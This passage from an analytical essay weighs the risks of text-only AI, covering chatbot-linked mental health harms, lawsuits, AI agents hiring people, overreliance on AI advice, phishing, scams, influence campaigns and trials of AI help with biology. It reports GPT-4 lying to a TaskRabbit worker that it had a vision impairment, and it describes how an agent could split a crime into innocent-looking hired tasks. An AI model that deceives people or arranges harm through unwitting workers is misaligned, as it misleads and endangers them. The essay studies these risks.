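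0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people.

Both numbers count users who appeared to be in trouble, whatever the cause and whatever ChatGPT replied, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. The first figure includes, for example, someone who asks for a crisis line and then calls it. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because the same person may be in crisis for months.

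These conversations are also hard to detect. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. It surely also misses people who hide their plans.

Estimating harm from these rates would require knowing how often a reply left someone worse off than no reply would have. OpenAI's published test results don't measure this. In test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Multiplying 1.2 million people by the remaining 9% would not give the number harmed, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, and a reply that falls short of the company's standard does not necessarily hurt anyone.

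### Causes and coincidences

The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. Many of them would have written to it in their last days, and some of the transcripts would be distressing. A distressing transcript is therefore weak evidence by itself that the conversation caused the death.

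By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised suicide risk by only 1%, that would mean about 720 additional deaths a year, far too few to stand out in national statistics. Neither the absence of a visible rise in suicides nor a large number of lawsuits can establish whether ChatGPT raises the risk.

Lonely and depressed people are also more likely to seek out a companion that is always available, so heavy users would be in worse health than other people even if chatbots were harmless. Chail, for example, had heard comforting voices since childhood, and Sarai was partly a new form of that experience. One way around this problem is to compare the same population before and after a model changes. OpenAI released and withdrew its April 2025 update within days, for reasons unrelated to users' health, so the company could check whether signs of delusion rose and fell with the update. A week may be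 too short to show much, though, if the harm builds up over months.

Chatbots can also help people. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used the chatbot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among the depressed users, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, clearly more than on the waiting list. This shows that text can relieve serious distress, contrary to the view that text alone can do nothing. But the researchers had trained Therabot on dialogues written with clinical experts, and staff monitored its messages, so the trial provides little evidence about general-purpose chatbots used without supervision.

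Even so, some of the individual cases are fairly persuasive. Chail asked for approval in his messages and got it, his journal and interviews show that he took the chatbot's replies seriously, and experts for both sides thought the replies may have strengthened his resolve. That is reasonable evidence that the chatbot contributed, though not that he would have stayed at home without it. The case also counts against the reader premise, which assumes that readers can recognise harmful text and want to avoid it. A person who is losing touch with reality may not recognise it, and Chail wanted to be told that he could go ahead.

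The claim that text-only AI adds little to existing risks is easier to defend than the claim that it is safe. Friends, cults and internet forums have all encouraged people in delusions and violence, and nobody has shown that chatbots do so more often per hour of conversation. But human confidants sometimes get tired, alarmed or bored, and the resulting interruptions may protect people.

### Speech or product

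American courts have to decide whether a chatbot's words are speech, which the First Amendment protects, or part of a product, which its maker must design with reasonable care. If the words are speech, many of these suits may fail even where the conversations caused harm.

The main ruling so far came in Garcia's case in May 2025. Judge Anne Conway wrote that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech, as Brittain reported. She said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", a qualifier that Goldman emphasises in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, and she treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed.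 Mealey's' *Judge* (2025), a legal news report, therefore overstated the ruling when it summarised the opinion as holding that the chatbot is a product and that its outputs are not protected. Design and ideas are difficult to separate in a language model, because a tendency to agree with users is a design choice, but users encounter it only in the text the model produces.

Because the case settled, no appeals court will review the ruling, and other judges need not follow it. In a similar dispute over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by a victim's widow, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

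Defamation law also applies to a chatbot's words. Because it deals with what a statement means and whether it is false, a plaintiff does not have to argue that the output is something other than speech. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue Google over false accusations of sexual assault that he says its chatbot Bard produced.

The attorneys general who sued in October have largely avoided the problem. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. OpenAI itself made those claims to parents and customers, so a court can decide whether they were misleading without first deciding what kind of thing a chatbot's reply is.

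## People who carry out what the text says

Jaswant Singh Chail made his plan before he started using his chatbot. Most people who act on an AI's text have more ordinary reasons. Somebody pays them to follow it, or the answer looks right and they have other work to do. Häggström's point that an AI without robots can use humans applies to both situations.

### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known example comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without help. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included an excerpt in which the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Many retellings imply that the idea came from GPT-4 itself.

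*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' account of its own test, describes something more modest. In the prompt, the testers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so it wrote commands such as "click on Send", and a researcher carried them out by hand and described the resulting page in text.

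GPT-4 wrote an advertisement offering $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes. But logging in required another CAPTCHA, and the model decided to pass it to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer, but another puzzle appeared. This time the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle, but it had expired by the time the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

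The experimenters therefore suggested hiring someone, provided the money, carried out the actions and supplied one step of the reasoning, while GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, conducted the conversation and came up with the lie. ARC Evals allowed this much help because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of the models of the time. The testers later concluded, in *ARC Evals new report*, that casual users were highly unlikely to get these versions of GPT-4 close to surviving and copying themselves on their own.

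The test is more informative about the worker, because nobody had scripted the worker's side of the conversation. The worker noticed something odd, asked the right question, and carried on after getting an answer they had no way to check. One case can't show how often people would do this, but it shows that suspicion alone may not stop someone from going along with a request.

The researcher read every browser command before carrying it out, so in this test GPT-4 was very nearly a text-only system. The researcher could have refused to send the lie, but had taken on the job of carrying out the model's commands. Anyone who pastes a chatbot's commands into a computer without reading them closely is doing something similar.

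### RentAHuman

In 2023 a researcher had to do the clicking for an AI model to hire someone, but in February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people directly. Agents can connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools, and the site holds the payment until the requester approves the work. By December the home page, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles, a count of people who have offered to work rather than of completed jobs.

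An agent that posts a job this way is not text-only, but the physical work still depends on a worker who reads the listing and decides whether to do it.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February, about two weeks after the first ones appeared. They found that 99 of them, or 32.7%, had come through channels meant for software: 47 through MCP and 52 through the site's ordinary programming interface. The median price across all listings was $25 per worker. They also identified six kinds of abuse:

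| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phone a public institution, confirm its opening hours and send the result to a web address |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open new email accounts, with up to 100 workers |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with up to 500 workers |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |
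| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Take someone else's place in job interviews and daily meetings |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with a code that protects an account |

These categories are broad. One listing that the researchers classed as security-relevant asked someone to stand at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Krook's longer quotation of it shows that an agent was ordering a Pepsi for its user, David. Mehta and Deshkumar also cite earlier studies that found abusive work in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where humans hire humans. The share on RentAHuman was about 10%, which favours the marginal version of the argument, though the site was only two weeks old.

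In a later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), human coders read 779 job listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that 378 (48.5%) asked for action in the physical world. The requester's account was labelled "human" for 676 listings, "other" for 31, and as an agent or bot for only 72 (9%). Those 72 listings came from 20 display names.

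The fall from 33% to 9% does not show that AI employers had left, because the two studies measured different things. Mehta and Deshkumar recorded how each listing reached the site, while YeckehZaare recorded the label the site displayed. The two can conflict, as they did in February, when the site labeled 300 of the 303 listings "human", including all 99 that had come through the software channels. The dates also matter, because the share posted through those channels had already fallen to 24% after the launch week.

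Neither number measures how many employers are autonomous AIs. The 33% includes programmers who post jobs with a ten-line script and no AI, and excludes agents that post through the ordinary web page. Users or the platform assign the labels, and nobody outside can verify them. Some listings show strong signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and other listings gave workers an address for their results that works only on the poster's computer, which a person would be unlikely to do. But even if an agent wrote a listing, its user may have told it exactly whom to hire and why.

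Use still seems small. In February the listings had places for 12,049 workers, and requesters had filled 0.8% of them. In *Hire a human*, an October article for El País, Pérez Colomé (2026) called the site's success symbolic for now. The site's founder told the newspaper that most listings came from humans who run or use agents. In Budapest, an artist who wanted to try out the platform paid someone $70 to spend two hours holding up a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job".

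### Harmless pieces of a harmful plan

Another of Pérez Colomé's examples is a better test of the reader premise. A listing in Porto offered €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. It gave no reason, and somebody did it. There may have been nothing wrong with the task, but the worker had no way to know.

Krook describes how an agent could exploit such ignorance by splitting a crime into tasks that are each legal. For a bank robbery, it might hire one person to rent a van, another to drive it to an address and a third to teach the robber to pick locks. Each worker reads only a harmless request. If one van rental in 10,000 served a crime, workers would have to turn down 9,999 honest jobs to stop it by refusing. The reader premise fails here even if every worker is sensible and decent.

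Someone who can see all the tasks is best placed to recognize the plan. A platform, for example, could notice that one account wants a van, a driver and a lock-picking lesson on the same day. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, using features such as keywords and prices, that would have caught every listing they had judged abusive, but they wrote the rules after seeing those listings. The rules also apply to one listing at a time, and an agent that spread its tasks over several accounts and websites would be much harder to catch.

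Criminal law has long dealt with people who use unwitting helpers. Krook cites an old English case, *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. The law treats someone in her position as an innocent agent and holds whoever arranged the crime responsible.

If an AI arranges a crime and the people who carry it out don't know what they are part of, there may be nobody to convict. Suppose a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people who believe they are working for an ordinary company. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the workers did not know about it. The law does not treat the agent as a person who can form an intention.

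Krook works through five scenarios and considers the liability of the user, the AI, the developer and the worker in each. Of the 20 results, the party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine, and the other ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected. This tally overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine are for the AI itself, which no court could convict. If a user deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime, the user is guilty in the normal way. The gap is real mainly where the agent departed from an innocent request or where nobody can find the user.

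Krook proposes closing this gap with strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users and workers who take risks that are common knowledge. This makes sense for users, who choose to give an agent a credit card, but is harder to defend for workers, who know least about the plan. Existing law already gives workers some reason to ask questions, because a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though the TaskRabbit worker did ask and was lied to.

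### Answers that people do not check

An AI does not need to hire people who already come to it for advice. They usually have the whole text and are free to reject it, so the important question is whether they can tell a bad answer from a good one.

Experiments suggest that they often can't unless somebody shows them the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people reasoning questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers instructed some models to always argue for the correct answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

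When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they did not, the unreliable model persuaded them 48% of the time, and the reliable one did no better. Participants generally trusted the model until they saw evidence of its mistakes. People in an earlier test did no better than guessing on the questions, so these results apply best to advice on matters the reader does not understand.

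A good record can make people easier to mislead. In the first experiment, some participants had seen the model give four correct answers in a row. When it then argued for a false answer, it moved their confidence about as far as when it argued for a true one. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 24 people. But it is directly relevant to the worry that a system could behave well until a bad answer would be useful to it.

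Access to an AI also makes people less willing to admit that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose questions that their model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, and in the first experiment they did so 36% of the time without an AI and 6% of the time when they could consult one.

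In a later experiment, people without the AI were correct 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With it, they were correct 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 76. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 for each wrong one made people consult the AI slightly less and raised their accuracy to 17%, still well below that of people who had no AI. When the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, people hardly ever declined it.

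Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions the model would get wrong, so their results do not show how often AI advice misleads people in normal use. They note that following an AI is usually rational because its answers are usually good, so readers need to do more than be sceptical. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and participants rejected it in 30.5% of trials. About two thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. They rejected between 35% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen presented the advice. Richer displays made people follow the AI more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

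*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, is an early real example. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. They had the training to check the citations and could have settled the question by searching a legal database. Instead, one of them asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The damage stayed small because the other side had a strong interest in looking the cases up. Courts have since penalised many other lawyers for the same mistake.

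### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Software companies formalize this check. When a programmer proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, a colleague normally reviews it before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI.

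By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that any human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

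The change is larger in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests the company used to make, it now makes about 310. The number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to roughly 99, a ninefold increase. Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total than before, but they could not keep up with the growth.

The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, and they did not seem to need more fixes soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps the AI's code was good enough to need less review, or the automated reviewers caught most of the mistakes. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

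Other software projects show weaker signs of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI than for those without. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

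### When review works

Review can protect people if the checker has time, knows the subject and can test the answer without relying on the system that produced it. At the company in the pull request study, reviewers had the expertise but not the time. The lawyers in *Mata* had the expertise and could have tested the answer, but didn't. Participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues had only a few minutes and no way to test the model's answers, and most learned to distrust the unreliable model once the researchers gave them the correct answers.

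The way a system presents its answers can make them easier to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which citing sources helped people reject wrong answers, whereas adding an explanation could just make them rely on the system more. This fits the other results, since a source gives the reader something to look up, while an explanation is more text from the same system. Overreliance also fell when checking was made more worthwhile.

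Tests work best when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Anyone can look up a citation in a minute, and a computer can check a suitably written mathematical proof. A long program is harder to check, because making sure it is right may take a reviewer almost as long as it would have taken a person to write it. Many reviewers now ask an AI for help. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. This saves time but makes the reviewer's judgement less independent, especially if the same model wrote the code.

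Reviewers also tend to check less carefully as a system improves, which may be reasonable if its errors are accidents. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 80, so 20 mistakes get through. A better model makes only 10 mistakes, and a less careful reviewer catches one. Nine get through, so people are still better off. But this assumes that the mistakes are no worse than before. If training has favoured answers because of what readers do after receiving them, the mistakes that get through could be the most harmful ones, and a low error rate would not be much reassurance.

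Some answers cannot be tested in time. If a government asks an oracle which of two energy policies will serve the country better over 30 years, it cannot look up the answer, and experts may disagree. Its officials can refuse the advice, but they are in much the same position as the participants who never learned the correct answers.

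## Fraud and dangerous instructions

The reader premise is weak for fraud because the readers it relies on are the victims. It is even weaker for instructions for making a weapon, because the only reader may be the person who wants the weapon. In these cases, defenders of text-only AI tend to fall back on the marginal version of the argument, that a model adds little to the existing risk. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's messages with a person's, or by comparing how people do with a model and with only the internet.

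### Phishing

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, open a file or give away a password. In spear phishing, the sender writes to one person and mentions details that make the message believable, such as the person's research. This used to take a lot of work because somebody had to learn about the target, write the email, translate it if the target spoke another language, and keep up the conversation if the target replied. Most criminals only had time to send either one crude message to thousands of people or careful messages to a few.

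Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that researching a target and writing a phishing email by hand took about 34 minutes in total. An automated tool did both for about four cents, and its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers then sent emails to 101 people they had recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive what they thought was targeted marketing.

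Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 people at a university, as part of its anti-phishing training. Starting with only email addresses, they used freely available models on their own computers to search for information and write the messages.

| Study | Type of email | Share who clicked |
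|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted spam | 12% |
| | One email by human experts, sent to a whole group | 54% |
| | Individual emails by AI | 54% |
| | Individual emails by AI, with human corrections | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic | 3.9% |
| | Individual emails by AI | 10.0% |
| | Individual emails by people | 24.2% |

The two studies compared AI phishing emails with different kinds of human-written email, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether AI writes them as well as people do. In the smaller study, experts wrote a single email about research jobs, which happened to suit the recipients, who were students and researchers. In the larger study, people wrote a separate email for each recipient, and these got more than twice as many clicks as the model's. The smaller study also had only about 25 people per group, so a click rate of 54% in one group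 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

Czybik and colleagues found that it made no difference whether a person or a model wrote generic emails. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier test on about 9,000 university employees, similarly found the model's emails at least as effective as human ones. Good writing by itself therefore seems to add little to mass phishing. Emails become more effective when they include personal details, which used to be expensive to add.

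Suppose a fraudster targets 1,000 employees. At the rates in the larger study, a generic email would get about 39 clicks, and emails personalised by a model would get about 100 for roughly $30. Emails personalised by hand would get about 242, but at 34 minutes each they would take 14 weeks of full-time work. A gang that wants to deceive one company's treasurer can easily spend 34 minutes on an email, so the model changes little for them. It matters far more to people who previously had the resources to send only the generic email.

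After someone clicks, the attacker usually still needs a password or a payment to cause a loss. Both studies stopped at the click, so neither measured how many people would have lost something.

Model refusals offer little protection. Heiding and colleagues found that most models declined to write a phishing email when asked for one outright, but a good phishing email can have the same text as a genuine invitation. The two then differ only in the sender's intention, which the model has no way to detect.

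Models can also help defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, so the test doesn't show that the filter would be tolerable in an office. Czybik and colleagues recommend assuming that some people will click and limiting the damage one mistake can do.

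### Scams that take weeks

In romance-baiting, scammers befriend someone by text message for weeks before steering them to a fake investment site. Keeping up the conversation is the largest expense. Criminal syndicates run much of this fraud from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of human trafficking. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

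All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to write replies to victims' messages, polish their own drafts, or translate them into languages they didn't speak. None of the insiders described a scam that a model ran from start to finish. They said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. This supports the marginal version of the argument, but only while forced labour remains cheaper.

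To find out whether a model could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to exchange text messages with two strangers every day for a week. One stranger was a person and the other was a model posing as one. On the last day, each tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% installed the app at the model's request and 18% at the person's. The volunteers also rated the model as more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages.

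These percentages represent only ten people and four people. The model recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and experienced scammers might have done better. The choice of app does not explain the model's higher trust ratings as easily. Those ratings suggest that a model can keep up a false friendship for a week at least as well as a briefly trained person, but installing an app does not show that the volunteers would have handed over their savings.

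Scammers have begun to automate some conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators used an automated chatbot and also prompted ChatGPT to write messages.

### Influence campaigns

Propagandists face the same obstacles as fraudsters, and they also need an audience. In 2024, after OpenAI had shut down several covert campaigns, its investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helped such groups write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. "You can generate the content," he said in a report carried by LAist, but without a credible way to put it in front of people "you're going to struggle".

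OpenAI scores the impact of the campaigns it finds from 1 to 6, and few have scored above 2. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, described two that did. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI gave a Russian campaign in Latin America a 5 and an Iranian one a 4, and these were its first high scores.

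The Russian operators ran a fake research centre, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In a fake recording from May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government had to deny this publicly, which is good evidence that the rumour spread but doesn't show how many people believed it. The centre's employees wrote most of its published material themselves.

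The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. The comments were the easiest part for a model to produce, and they achieved the least. The articles reached readers because editors with an existing audience agreed to publish them, but even these often got little response.

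OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. That supports the marginal version of the argument, though OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use different companies' models for different stages of their work, so no single company sees everything.

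### What the fraud figures can tell us

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. This was about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported internet crime losses that year. Total losses rose by 26%, or about $4.3 billion, so even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

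The true share could be higher, because people who lose money to a well-written message often can't tell that a model wrote it. The FBI warned that its figure might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. In investment scams, the largest category, it could link $632 million of $8.6 billion in losses to AI. But the count also covers cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), and a text-only system produces none of these. Some of the scams would also have worked without AI. Language models may therefore have added more or less to fraud losses than the FBI's figure of $893 million.

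On this evidence, the marginal version of the argument is roughly right about how convincing a single message is, but wrong about how many tailored messages a fraudster can afford to send. Nobody has shown how much more money victims have lost as a result.

### Does a model only repeat what a search would find?

For dangerous instructions, the marginal version of the argument rests on Noah Smith's point that a determined person with a search engine could find whatever a model can teach. But a model can also answer questions about the documents a search engine finds. Someone whose experiment has failed can describe what happened and ask what went wrong, which previously required a patient expert. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical laboratory problems of this kind. The leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even on questions in their own specialities,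 according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

The first trials, however, found little benefit from using a language model. In early 2024 the think tank RAND compared teams that planned a fictional biological attack with and without one, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. Around the same time, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 biologists and students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of their written answers by an average of less than one point out of ten, a difference that could have been due to chance. Both trials used models from 2023 and tested only work on paper.

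### The trial at a desk

Zhang and colleagues gave biology problems from eight sets of test questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The ten without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, using several of the best models of mid-2025 for one task and only the internet for the next. The other 47 did the programming tasks, each with either the models or only the internet throughout. Everyone had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

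Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as without them (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts using only the internet on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a virologist.

The trial's design may also have inflated the effect. Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Answering a hard virology question with only a search engine takes a lot of persistence, and they had little reason to persist. A terrorist would presumably have more. This could explain part of the fourfold difference, though probably not all of it.

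The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On many of these questions, novices would have done best to copy the model's answer, and they lowered their scores when they didn't. The trial therefore mainly measured how well the models answer biology questions, and only partly what a novice can do with the answers.

### The trial at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge would help in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked four hours a day on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters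 switched off. Staff taught them laboratory safety and the basics of using a language model, and otherwise left them to work things out.

The models made no detectable difference to how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

This result leaves much uncertain because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

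Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with a model, 69% kept a cell culture healthy, compared with 55% of those without one. The group with a model also succeeded about six days sooner and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered main comparison.

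Of the 76 people who had only the internet, 71 didn't finish, despite having a stocked laboratory, eight weeks and unlimited searching. Finding a method evidently isn't most of the work, as Smith's argument requires. A good tutor could therefore help a lot, but the models of mid-2025 didn't help much.

### Why the two trials came out differently

Some laboratory skills are hard to put into words, such as handling cells without contaminating them or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most useful resource, above any single model. Watching someone do a procedure apparently helped more than reading about it.

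A written test also supplies the question, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, know what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, they often recommended the wrong materials, and participants who didn't know enough to spot the mistake requested them. The group with models made its first requests sooner than the other group, but those requests were correct no more often.

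A project with several steps makes any remaining weakness costly. If each step has to work before the next can, and p₁ to pₙ are the chances of completing each one, then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose a project has two planning steps and three manual steps. A novice with only the internet has a 50% chance of completing each planning step and a 20% chance of completing each manual step, so the chance of finishing the project is 0.2%. If a model raises the chance of completing each planning step to 95%, the success rate on a test of planning alone would rise from 25% to 90%, but the chance of finishing the whole project would rise only from 0.2% to 0.7%. In a laboratory trial with 75 people using the model and 75 using only the internet, there would be an even chance that nobody in either group finished.

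The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that the model helps as much with planning in the laboratory as it did in the test, which the mistakes over DNA put in doubt. But it shows how a fourfold effect at a desk is compatible with no visible effect in the laboratory. A low success rate is also only partly reassuring, because the overall chance in the example more than tripled, and if enough people tried, there would be more than three times as many successes.

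Neither trial could measure whether models lead more people to try, because the researchers paid their participants, whereas a would-be attacker may give up at the first difficult paper. Hong and colleagues found that people with models started more of the tasks, so one of the larger effects of models outside the laboratory may be to encourage people to start. Both teams also chose novices. Someone with a biology degree who lacks one piece of knowledge might gain more from a model than a beginner would, because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers.

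### What the developers' safeguards imply

AI companies already treat some text about biology as dangerous. Anthropic ran small trials in which novices planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without its models. Zhang and colleagues report that the models helped noticeably and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had not established that the model needed these protections but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with its ChatGPT agent.

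The protections include filters that block a model's replies on certain biological topics, even in an ordinary chat window where no program acts on the text. A company would have no safety reason to use these filters if it were confident in the strong version of the argument, or if it thought a model offered nothing beyond what a search engine does. The filters cost money and sometimes hinder legitimate biologists. But they also protect a company's reputation and legal position, so they are imperfect evidence of what its staff believe about the danger.

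Some critics think the companies overestimate the danger because their thresholds rely heavily on written tests. The laboratory trial is these critics' best evidence. Before it began, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would succeed. They overestimated both success rates and expected a large benefit that did not appear. Their error matters because "meaningful" help to a novice has no agreed definition, so companies have to rely on similar expert judgement.

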